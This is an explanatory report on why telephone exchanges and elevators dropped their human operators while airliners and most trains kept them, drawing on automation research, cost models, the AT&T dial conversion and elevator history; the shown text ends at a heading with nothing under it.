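# Why Some Industries Kept Human Operators and Others Removed Them

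## What operators do and what removing them means

An operator is a person whose job is to control or directly supervise a machine while it runs. Telephone exchanges, elevators, trains, aircraft, chemical plants and port cranes all once depended on operators. Engineers later built automatic controls that could do much of the work in each case. Some industries then began to run the machines with nobody assigned to them, though often years after the controls were ready. In this report, "operator removal" means that step. Other industries kept a person in charge, and many still do.

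Passengers ride elevators without an operator, but airliners still have pilots even though automation does much of the steering. Inagaki (2003) notes in *Adaptive Automation* that pilots in cruise often hand both lateral and vertical navigation to the automation, and that an aircraft can land itself where the runway has the right equipment. Yet the federal rule *Composition of flight crew* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires US airlines to fly with at least two pilots. CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, checked for updates in February 2026, has the same wording.

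Elevators could do without operators partly because an elevator in trouble can stop and remain in a safe state, a condition that a machine can enter by itself and stay in without harm. An aircraft in flight has no safe state. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a heavily cited paper on industrial control, recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, but notes that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. Safe states can't be the whole explanation, because trains can stop too, and most mainline trains still carry a driver.

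### The parts of the job

An operator's work can be split into five parts. Routine control means running the machine through its normal cycle, such as levelling an elevator car with the floor or holding a heading. Monitoring means watching that the process is going as it should. Fault handling means working out what has gone wrong and fixing it. Many operators also deal with people, such as by answering passengers' questions or clearing a doorway. Many also bear responsibility, meaning that a named person has to answer for what the machine does. For example, the rule that sets the number of pilots also requires the airline to designate one of them as pilot in command.

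Researchers who study control tend to concentrate on the technical parts. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), for instance, divides the supervision of automation into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience, and does not include passengers or liability. That list is reasonable for designing a control panel, but it does little to explain why an operator's job survives, because a device that takes over routine control may leave the other four parts of the job unchanged. These residual tasks are whatever the operator still did once routine control was automatic.

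Residual tasks are a large part of why whole occupations so rarely vanish. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, including boardinghouse keepers, who lost their customers, and telegraph operators, whose technology became obsolete. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. In other occupations affected by automation, machines took over some tasks and people kept the rest, and employment sometimes grew. Nineteenth-century machinery removed 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but the number of weaving jobs rose because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities.

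Bessen counted occupations, which is coarser than counting posts. A city can run one metro line without drivers while "train driver" remains a census category. So operator removal is more common than his figure of one in 271 suggests, and it makes more sense to look for it machine by machine.

Doing so requires testing whether the automation was really available. In 2013 Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning specialists to rate 70 occupations, and judged 37 fully automatable with existing technology. Accountants, bank loan officers and couriers were on the list. Three years later Bessen could find none of the 37 that had been completely automated. He pointed out that either the ratings were wrong or substantial economic or technical obstacles had prevented automation. The ratings alone can't show which.

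Feasible automation is a stricter standard. It requires that automation has already done the operator's routine work in regular service somewhere, not only in a trial. The operator's continued presence needs further explanation only where such automation exists. The standard covers routine work but not the residual tasks. Autopilots easily meet it for cruising flight, for example, but that is little evidence of how an aircraft with nobody in the cockpit would handle an engine fire.

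### Levels of automation

Automation also comes in degrees. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a scale that engineers in many fields went on to use. In the simplified version that Inagaki gives, it has ten levels:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
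| 2–4 | The computer lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, and tells the person always, only on request, or only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

Inagaki places an airliner's collision-avoidance system at level 4. It calls out an instruction such as "climb", and the pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. They can disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong, and the system cannot move the aircraft itself.

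Giving a whole machine a single level of automation can mislead. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of function (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. The collision-avoidance system gathers and analyses its data without the crew's help, but the crew still does the flying.

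The scale is also a poor guide to staffing. It assumes there is a person and describes how that person and a computer divide a decision. A plant can have a protective device working at level 10 in a room full of operators. Railways avoid this problem by using their own scale, the grades of automation, whose highest grade is for trains with no staff assigned to them.

### Where the people go

Machines that run without an operator still need people. Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that even highly automated electric power networks need human beings for supervision, maintenance and improvement. When an elevator or a metro train runs unattended, people still repair it and answer its alarms. Supervision often moves to a remote operations centre, where a few people watch many distant machines. The operator is no longer on the wage bill, but the system still depends on human judgement,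 now exercised from further away and with less information.

An operator's distance from the machinery can matter a good deal. *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 article by Strauch that borrows Bainbridge's title, describes an oil pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre, hundreds of miles away in Edmonton, Alberta. The operators took them for signs of a harmless break in the flow of oil, the kind that forms where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. More pressure fixes such a break, so they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out through the hole. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. They didn't correct it for more than 17 hours, until they heard from someone at the site. By then over 800,000 gallons had escaped, and the cleanup cost more than $1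 billion. The accident shows that "unattended" machinery can still fail through human error, but one case can't show that remote supervision is worse in general, and no operator could have stood beside every mile of pipe.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper explains why the people who remain may struggle. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operators. In practice, this means operators monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

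Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions. One who has spent months watching a screen tends to overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the plant or from his own last adjustment. He also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so. He also has to take over when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

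Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, operators can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was given the job for deciding faster and weighing more factors than a person can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

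Strauch describes later accidents that fit Bainbridge's argument. On one cruise ship, the captain and his deputy gave the automatic navigation system unsuitable settings, and the ship began to wander. They handed the watch to the second mate, who didn't know about the settings. He switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do, but his corrections made the ship swing more and more widely until it heeled to 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured. This is almost exactly the oscillation that Bainbridge described. But Strauch chose his accidents because they illustrate her points, and accident files leave out the occasions when an operator caught a fault. The accidents are therefore good evidence that the mechanism is real, but weak evidence about how often it outweighs the benefit of having an operator there.

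Bainbridge expected operators to stay, and her remedies were meant to keep them capable rather than replace them. She recommended some hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response regardless of cost. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

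Her argument also shows how an operator can keep a post but lose most of the power that went with it. Where automation is feasible, the operator may therefore be removed, kept with real authority, or kept as a nominal operator, who holds the post and the responsibility but has little real power over the outcome. Authority is real if the person could learn enough in the time available to disagree with the machine, and could then do something about it. A level 6 veto that lasts ten minutes might meet this test, but one that lasts two seconds probably wouldn't. The same person can have real authority over some decisions and only nominal authority over others. For example, a pilot might have full authority over where to land but almost none over a failure that is finished before anyone can react.

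### When removal pays

Inagaki describes an old design strategy called economic allocation: give a function to a person whenever automating it would cost more than hiring someone to do it. The same reasoning extends to a whole post. Removal pays when

n·w + V > K + R + ΔL

The left side is what the owner gains each year, where n is the number of staff needed to fill one post on all shifts, w is the yearly cost of each, and V is the yearly gain in output, for example from running through meal breaks. The right side is what the owner gives up. K is the cost of conversion spread over its useful life, R is the cost of the staff who remain, and ΔL is the change in expected accident loss, which is negative if the machine is safer without an operator.

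In an example with invented figures, a loading machine runs day and night, 8,760 hours a year. One person works about 1,750 of those hours, so n, the number of people needed to keep one operator at the machine, is 5.

| Term | Invented basis | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| n·w | 5 people at $80,000 | $400,000 |
| V | No stops for breaks or shift changes | $60,000 |
| K | $1.5 million over 10 years at 8% interest | $224,000 |
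| R | A fifth of a $450,000 remote post, plus $40,000 for call-outs | $130,000 |
| ΔL | Yearly chance of a $20 million accident rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | $20,000 |

The left side comes to $460,000 and the right side to $374,000, so removal saves $86,000 a year. But that saving depends on five machines sharing one remote post. If the site had only one machine, R would be $490,000, more than the entire left side. If the machine ran only on weekday day shifts, n would fall to little more than 1, and the wages saved wouldn't cover the cost of conversion. Automating nine-tenths of the operator's tasks saves hardly any of n·w if somebody still has to be there for the last tenth.

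With the other figures unchanged, removal breaks even when ΔL, the accident term, reaches $106,000. If the worst accident costs $20 million, its yearly probability can rise by about half a percentage point before removal loses money. If it costs $2 billion, the probability can rise by only about one in 19,000 a year, and no single site has an operating record long enough to rule out an increase that small. So where accidents are rare and very costly, ΔL depends mostly on what the owner can prove, and to whom.

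The formula covers only the owner's costs and gains, but the owner does not always have the final decision. An airline that found its second pilot uneconomic could not remove that pilot in the United States. Unions that can shut a port and passengers who refuse to board also influence whether operators stay. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because automating some kinds of operation may cost more than the product is worth. The formula includes that reason but omits Bainbridge's other one, that the public may not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

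Law, bargaining and public trust need to be explained separately from the sum. Treating a legal ban as an infinite K and the threat of a strike as a very large one would give the right answer, but only because someone had already found out who held the veto and what they wanted in exchange for it. Similarly, ΔL includes harm to bystanders only as far as courts and insurers make the owner pay for it, while a regulator may count all of that harm.

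## Why telephone operators outlasted the automatic switch

In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the US network through its regional Bell companies, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed on June 4, 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021, published in *Management Science* in 2024), Feigenbaum and Gross used company archives, newspapers and census records to explain why the change took nearly 90 years.

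Counting from 1889 is a little unfair, because a new invention isn't yet practical. But by 1904 AT&T was studying Strowger exchanges that were doing operators' routine work in regular service at independent companies in Dayton, Grand Rapids and several other cities. AT&T still kept its last local operators for another 74 years. Safety can't explain much of that delay, since a wrong connection rarely hurt anyone.

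### What the operator did

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange. When a lamp signaled a call, an "A" operator answered and asked for the number, which in a large city was an exchange name and four digits. If her board reached both lines, she connected them herself. More often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. Some calls also needed an operator at a "tandem" board to reach the right exchange. The A operator monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times she handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, while a B operator handled 800 to 1,000.

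Dial service gave part of the operator's work to the caller. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors that connected the caller's line to the one dialled. For local calls, operators no longer had to ask for the number, pass the call along or plug in the wires. They still connected long-distance calls, looked up numbers, handled emergencies and served subscribers who had no dial.

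These remaining tasks kept many people employed. In 1917, AT&T's engineers expected the switch to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a companion study of the workers, counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. By 1940 about 60% of Bell telephones had dials, but the industry still had more operators than in 1920, when dial service was new. The operators were also older. Young white American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly hired, fell from 69% of operators in 1920 to 28% in 1940, partly because the remaining work required more experience.

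### Why big cities came first

Manual switching became harder as the network grew, because the number of possible connections rose much faster than the number of subscribers. A network of n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 subscribers make 4,950 pairs and 10,000 make 49,995,000, about ten thousand times as many.

Manual switching became harder as cities grew because of how the system was laid out. One exchange typically served up to 10,000 subscribers, so a larger city needed several, connected by trunk lines. If callers rang subscribers at random, half of all calls would go to another exchange in a city with two equal exchanges, and nine-tenths would in a city with ten. More operators had to handle each of those calls. Operators also had to learn more exchange names and reach more positions on the board, so AT&T needed better operators as well as more of them. In a 1930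 company memorandum, W. M. Orbach warned that if growth continued, AT&T would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years.

Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible pairs. On that assumption, a switch that saves s per pair each year and costs F a year to own pays for itself when

s × n(n − 1)/2 > F

Suppose a switch just breaks even at 10,000 subscribers. Because savings depend on the square of n, the same switch would recover only about a ten-thousandth of its cost at 100 subscribers. Halving F through better engineering would lower the break-even size only to about 7,100 subscribers. A small exchange could buy a smaller switch, so the real gap was narrower, but the formula shows how AT&T could profit from dial service in Chicago decades before it could in a village.

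The order in which cities changed from manual to dial service fits this well. Engineers called the change a "cutover" because they cut the wires from the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment.

| First cutover | Cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,000 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,000 |
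| None by 1940 | 2,660 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of cities outside the largest 500. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial service.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. People don't call everyone they could call, and the number of people telephone companies employed per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial telephones. Those figures combine villages with cities and operators with linemen, so they could hide a steep rise in labour costs in the largest cities. Still, they are a reason to treat the square law as a rough explanation of why size mattered rather than a measured cost curve.

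Some of Strowger's earliest customers were small rural companies. A village with few calls still needed someone at the board all night, and many exchanges couldn't justify the wages. The automatic switch let them offer service around the clock. Scale mattered more to AT&T, which already had manual service that worked.

### Everything connected to the switchboard

AT&T had built its whole business on the assumption that an operator would answer. Numbering is the clearest example. Callers asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only digits, so AT&T printed letters next to the digits to let callers dial the first letters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without this idea.

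Other changes had to come with it:

- Billing: other workers had to take over the timing of calls and the tickets that A operators used to write.
- Equipment: subscribers needed new telephones and directories, and exchanges needed new wiring and sometimes new buildings. A city with some manual and some dial exchanges also needed special switchboards to connect the two.
- Pricing: dial service replaced wages with capital costs, and the company needed regulators' approval to change its rates.
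- Customers: people had to learn to dial. Telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations, and some customers resented doing the operator's work.

Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years. The cutover itself took a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the obstacle to automation was the connection between switching and the rest of AT&T. They reject residual tasks as the explanation because the company gave the operator's other duties to different workers without much trouble. They see a similar obstacle in the US tax authority's move to computers in the 1960s, which required new taxpayer numbers and a transfer of work from local branches to central offices. They suggest that such connections may also partly explain the slow adoption of AI.

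Their model shows how such connections can make a useful machine unprofitable. A firm carries out m activities, all of which depend on one shared task, in this case switching. Automating the shared task or any one activity costs θ. For each activity, automating the shared task lowers the cost by α/2, and so does automating the activity itself. There is also a saving of β when an activity and the shared task use the same method, whether manual or automatic. Leaving out a scaling factor, the running cost of an activity is then:

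| Choice | Cost | With invented values α = 0.2, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything manual | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Only switching automatic | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Everything automatic | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

In the example, a firm that automated only its switching would spend money on the change and end up with higher running costs, as happens whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything gives the lowest running cost, but the firm has to pay θ a total of m + 1 times instead of once, so it needs either a large market or a machine good enough to justify the whole conversion. The model makes the argument precise, but Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate α or β for AT&T, so it can't be used to measure how much of the delay came from interdependence.

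### What the cutovers changed

Feigenbaum and Gross also looked for these wider changes in the workforce. They read more than 26,000 newspaper pages and used an AT&T list to find 688 cities that had a first cutover by April 1940. Using the censuses of 1910 to 1940, they compared telephone employment before and after cutover with employment in cities that had not yet switched. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people because smaller cities usually switched all at once. Of these cities, 261 had cutovers.

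Their estimates, converted from logarithms, imply that the number of female operators fell by about 36%, less than the "nearly 50%" in their text. The number of female clerks rose by about 10% and male electrical engineers by 14%, while the number of electricians fell by 10%. The number of managers rose by 9%, even though the total local telephone workforce shrank by about 23%. One supervisor could watch a whole row of operators, but the work that replaced theirs was harder to supervise in large groups.

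These figures are good evidence that dial service reorganised the exchange, but weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay, since they begin when a city was ready to switch. Operators also did the job better in the early years, which was a simpler reason to wait. AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s produced no real savings or improvement in service, and the machines didn't match operators on speed and errors until about 1917. The two explanations overlap, because some of the engineering work went into making automatic exchanges work with manual ones. Interdependence and poor machines probably both explain the first three decades, and city size explains much more of the next six.

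### Other explanations for the delay

AT&T faced little competition in most places, so it may have had little reason to automate quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross compare the United States with Britain and Australia, which both introduced automatic service in 1912 but closed their last manual exchanges in 1976 and 1991 respectively. American-style regulation therefore wasn't necessary for a long delay. Monopoly may still have contributed, because state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both Britain and Australia. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they can't determine how competition would have affected the timing. It might have pushed AT&T to invest sooner, but it would also have split subscribers between companies and left each with fewer customers to pay for a switch.

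Rate-of-return regulation is a less convincing explanation, because if anything it should have encouraged AT&T to automate. Regulators limited AT&T's profit to a permitted return on its capital. This weakened the reward for cutting costs, but it also rewarded the company for owning more capital, including switches. Newspapers often reported that telephone companies raised their rates when they cut over to automatic switching and gave the cost of the equipment as the reason.

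The Depression and the Second World War slowed the conversion to dial service, but they were too brief to explain why it lasted until 1978. Companies planned few new cutovers after the crash, and wartime limits on copper almost stopped installation. Even so, the share of Bell telephones with dials rose from 32% to 60% between 1930 and 1940.

Unions could have resisted automatic switching, or companies could have adopted it to escape unions. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a cutover by 1940. A history of strikes had no statistically clear effect, and among the cities that did switch, neither unions nor strikes clearly predicted the date. Company-run unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s, so operators had little power to block the change. City population explained almost ten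 times as much of the variation as any other factor.

Companies also did not automate first where young women were hardest to hire, judging by local employment rates. AT&T complained of a shortage of operators, but it had helped create the shortage by growing so fast and recruiting so narrowly. It hired no Black operators until after 1940.

### What happened to the operators

The companion study follows both women who were already operators and the younger women who would otherwise have taken those jobs later. The existing operators are hard to trace because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them using family trees on FamilySearch, a public genealogy site whose users link their relatives to census records. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. This was only about one in six of the operators they started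 with, so they weighted the sample to make it more representative. They matched most of the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, and compared cities that had a cutover during the decade with cities that didn't.

Operators in cutover cities were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators ten years later, a fall of roughly a third. The effect was largest for women over 25, who were 12 to 14 points less likely to still have the job and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who were still working, a cutover raised the chance of having changed occupation or industry by about 11 points and the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10. Their occupations paid around 5% less, but that figure is based on typical 1940 pay for each occupation, so it doesn't capture changes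 in individual women's earnings. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards.

Younger women did better. In the smaller cities, the number of white American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50% to 80% after a cutover. The lost jobs equaled about 0.66% of all women in this group, working or not. Yet the share of the group with jobs changed by only 0.03 percentage points. Given the margin of error, an overall loss as large as the drop in operator jobs is unlikely but not impossible.

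Growth in other occupations offset most of the lost operator jobs. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often found office jobs with similar pay, and teenagers more often went into restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, although their data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction. They attribute the recovery to new demand for this kind of labour, partly because most of the added secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. In the cities that the early Depression hit hardest, that demand didn't appear, and young women's employment fell after the cutover.

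## How passengers came to ride elevators without attendants

AT&T had to rebuild a network before it could do without telephone operators, whereas a building's owner could automate an elevator without anyone else having to change equipment. Yet in 1945, more than half a century after inventors patented the first push-button controls, automatic elevators were still rare in New York, and attendants ran the rest.

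The popular explanation for why elevators kept their attendants is that passengers were afraid to ride without them. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a radio report by Henn for NPR, dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and describes passengers who stepped in, saw no operator and walked straight out. In Henn's account, the turning point was a 1945 strike by New York's attendants. Building owners then demanded a change, and manufacturers calmed the public with advertisements, a recorded voice and a red stop button.

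Henn interviewed Lee Gray, an architectural historian who has written more than 200 articles on elevators. But Gray's articles on the machinery suggest a different explanation for most of the delay. Until about 1950, manufacturers had not put together an automatic elevator that could handle rush-hour traffic in a tall office building.

### What attendants did

Attendants originally drove the car with a hand switch, judged by eye when to stop level with the floor, and opened and closed the doors. Lights or buzzers signaled where people were waiting, and attendants passed those floors if the car was full. In large buildings a "starter" supervised them, and cars left the lobby at regular intervals. Attendants also kept the doors from hitting people, and many passengers found their presence reassuring.

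Engineers found replacements for these tasks at different times:

| Attendant's task | Replacement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the car to a floor | Push buttons | Patents from 1886; in houses and small apartment buildings by the early 1900s |
| Stopping level with the floor | Automatic levelling | 1915 to early 1920s |
| Collecting passengers on the way | Collective control | Patents filed in 1925 |
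| Guarding the doors | Light beams, then sensitive edges, then an electrostatic field | 1932 to 1952 |
| Coordinating a group of busy cars | Automatic group control | Partly in 1925; in fully automatic office systems from the early 1950s |
| Reassuring and instructing passengers | Recorded voices and a link to an engineer | 1954–1955 |

Early push-button designs suited private houses. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by Gray, begins with John Clark, a Boston engineer whose 1886 design required the passenger to hold a button down until the car arrived. In 1891 Andrew Coyle applied for a patent on a system that needed only one press. But while anyone was in the car, a switch under its floor disconnected the buttons on the landings, so the car could carry only one passenger or party at a time.

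That limit mattered little in a house but a great deal in an office building. In a hypothetical example, a car that takes a minute to deliver one person and return can carry 60 people an hour. If it takes ten people at once and needs two and a half minutes for the round trip, it can carry 240. An owner with a crowded lobby therefore had reason to pay for an attendant who could fill the car.

The early automatic cars also had to run fairly slowly to stop level. Automatic levelling removed this limit by adding a smaller, slower motor. The main motor brought the car close to the floor, then the smaller one took over. Cams in the shaft worked a switch on the car, which kept the smaller motor running until the car was level. The manufacturer's centenary history, *Otis Elevator Company*, dates the invention to 1915 and its first use to US Navy mine-layers. Elevator World's *The Royal Institution’s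 Micro Leveling Elevator* gives the early 1920s, which is probably when automatic levelling became common in buildings.

In 1925 Otis engineers applied for patents on collective control, which stored calls and picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. One version needed no attendant. But passengers still had to open and close the doors by hand, and owners rarely installed it in busy buildings, according to Gray (2023) in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. He suspects that the power doors of the time raised safety concerns without an attendant to watch them.

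Otis sold large buildings a system called Signal Control, which stopped the car automatically but left an attendant to press the buttons and work the doors. The Empire State Building had 58 of these elevators. Its attendants no longer did the skilled part of the driving, but they kept their jobs because the buttons and doors still needed an operator.

Some owners used a compromise called dual control. An attendant ran the car during the morning, noon and evening rushes, and passengers ran it themselves when traffic was light. This makes it unlikely that fear was the main obstacle to removing attendants. An owner worried about nervous passengers would likely have kept the attendant in the quiet hours, when people were most likely to ride alone.

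Door protection took longer. In 1932 Westinghouse began advertising doors that stopped and reopened when a passenger interrupted a light beam. Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices* describes later designs, including a rubber edge that reversed the door on contact. In 1952 Otis patented a device that used an electrostatic field and could detect a person about four inches away. According to the patent, attendants had guarded the doors, and passenger-run elevators needed another safeguard.

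Otis included the field in Autotronic, its fully automatic system for busy buildings. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) describes an early installation in the California Company Building in New Orleans, where one car came down from the top floor whenever another left the lobby. An office building in Dallas had opened with self-service elevators a few months earlier. The archive dates an Otis picture of Autotronic to 1950, but Gray says Otis introduced the system in late 1952.

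Automation could have replaced attendants in small apartment buildings in the early 1900s, but not in busy office buildings until the early 1950s. The popular account does not distinguish between the elevators in these two kinds of building.

Even then, some people in the industry had doubts. Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, argued in a 1950 patent application that elevators without operators were impractical in offices with heavy traffic. But he also thought attendants took up space that passengers could use. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his proposal to put a television camera in each car and move the attendants to a console in the lobby, from which they would ask passengers where they were going and send the cars remotely.

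### Wages, old machinery and building rules

Owners had a financial reason to remove attendants long before 1945. In 1927 an Otis representative estimated that two apartment-house elevators running around the clock needed four attendants, at a total cost of about $4,000 a year. Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) reports that the Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and dismiss 65 of its 100 attendants, and that its management expected to recover the money within five years. That implies savings of at least $400,000 a year, or about $6,150 for each attendant dismissed, roughly six times the 1927 estimate of $1,000 per attendant.

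But elevators last a long time, and an owner who had recently bought a good one had little reason to replace it. The Woolworth Building, one of New York's best-known skyscrapers, modernised its elevators in 1947, when the hoisting machines were 35 years old and had each travelled at least 250,000 miles. Otis judged them fit for about another 35 years and added Signal Control. The new controls still required attendants, although the strike that supposedly turned owners against attendants had happened two years earlier.

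The Depression and the war had also held back construction. Otis's orders in 1946 were 42% above their previous peak in 1929, which the company attributed to pent-up demand for new elevators and modernisation. The timing also fits a reaction to the strike, but the figure covers the whole company, and many of the elevators ordered would still have needed attendants.

There is little evidence that building rules kept attendants in elevators. Elevators were subject to safety codes, but Gray, in articles on elevator controls, attributes the continued use of attendants to traffic and designers' caution, and mentions no law requiring them. When a Chicago union campaigned against automatic elevators in 1953, it appealed directly to tenants, which suggests that it had no such law to rely on.

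### The 1945 strike

The strike began on September 24, 1945, three weeks after the end of the Second World War. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages 1945* lists 15,000 strikers and says the strike lasted about six days. They struck over wages and hours, not automation, following a decision by the War Labor Board, the federal body that settled wartime labour disputes.

Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, explains how so few strikers stopped so much business. The strikers included elevator attendants, doormen, porters, boiler-room firemen and maintenance workers. More than 1.5 million people stayed home or milled around the streets because they couldn't or wouldn't climb dozens of flights of stairs. Mail deliveries stopped. Freeman reports that the economy lost an estimated $100 million. Henn describes the $100 million as lost taxes, but federal tax collections fell by $8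 million a day, which over six days comes to less than half that amount.

The Timaru Herald's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945) reported that about 250,000 clothing workers were idle because they refused to cross picket lines or to climb the stairs to their workshops. Freeman says their unions followed an unwritten law against crossing. Automatic elevators would have spared people the climb without removing the pickets.

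After mediation failed, Governor Thomas Dewey persuaded both sides to accept an arbitrator, and the attendants went back to work. The arbitrator later imposed terms that favoured the strikers.

The strike showed owners how much they depended on attendants, but earlier strikes had shown this too. In 1936, more than 10,000 workers in 2,500 buildings struck for two weeks, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936). A 1943 strike left thousands of people climbing the stairs at Radio City, where the main tower already had light beams guarding its elevator doors. Owners could not buy an automatic system after either strike because none yet existed for buildings like theirs.

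Events after 1945 also give little support to the idea that the strike was the turning point. Comparatively few modern operatorless elevators had been installed by 1953, according to Elevator World (2023). The early office installations were in Dallas and New Orleans, and by 1953 manufacturers said that Chicago led the country. The strike may have encouraged some New York owners to automate once they could, but it is not needed to explain this sequence of events.

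### Persuading passengers to press the button

Fear mattered more in the 1950s, when automatic elevators were ready for use. In 1954 *The New Yorker* reported that the public remained wary of self-service elevators. Owners of new buildings were installing automatic elevators but having attendants run them until tenants felt confident enough to press the buttons, much as some robotaxi companies later put safety monitors in their first cars. This is the best evidence that public distrust kept attendants employed, and it suggests that distrust delayed their removal by years rather than half a century.

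Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes one of the manufacturers' remedies, a recorded voice in the car. In the summer of 1954, Westinghouse installed its "Phantom Voice" in one of the ten automatic elevators in New York's National Distillers Building. Recordings asked passengers to choose a floor or let go of the door. If someone pressed the red emergency button, the car stopped and a message explained how to restart it. Some versions let passengers talk to an engineer through a speaker in the car. Otis introduced a similar system in June 1955. Gray told Henn that early advertisements showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car.

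The stop button was much older. A design patented in 1895 already had one, and so did Otis's 1925 plan for passenger control. In the 1950s, a recorded voice began to explain the button and direct passengers to a telephone.

People who had never operated an elevator held doors open, crowded the entrance and forgot to choose a floor, so a recorded voice that corrected them saved time as well as calming them. The manufacturers did not compare similar buildings with and without the voice, so its effect on trust is unknown.

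### The decline in attendants and the argument about crime

Thomas Shortman, a union president, said in November 1963 that New York had 10,000 elevator attendants, down 71% from 35,000 in 1950. His figures are round numbers rather than a census, but they indicate that most of the decline came after automatic elevators for busy offices became available. Shortman expected the job to disappear from the city within another decade.

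Unions argued that attendants protected passengers from each other. In 1953 Martin Dwyer, president of a Chicago local representing 4,000 attendants and starters, said that attendants could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings. He said some of his members carried badges and had limited police powers. Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953) reproduces the report of his remarks. Dwyer was trying to save his members' jobs, but removing attendants did leave passengers without a witness in a small closed space.

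Passengers had similar worries. The 1963 New York report mentions young women who wouldn't board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside. It also notes that no police figures showed an increase in crime since automatic elevators became popular, but it does not say whether the police counted crimes in elevators separately, so it is unclear whether those crimes rose. Some newer buildings put television cameras in their elevators and had the doorman watch the screens, which gave part of the attendant's job to an existing employee.

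A few attendants remain. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes protests over a plan to reassign about two dozen of them from five of New York's deepest subway stations. Others run historic elevators that still need a person at the controls.

### What people say and what they ride

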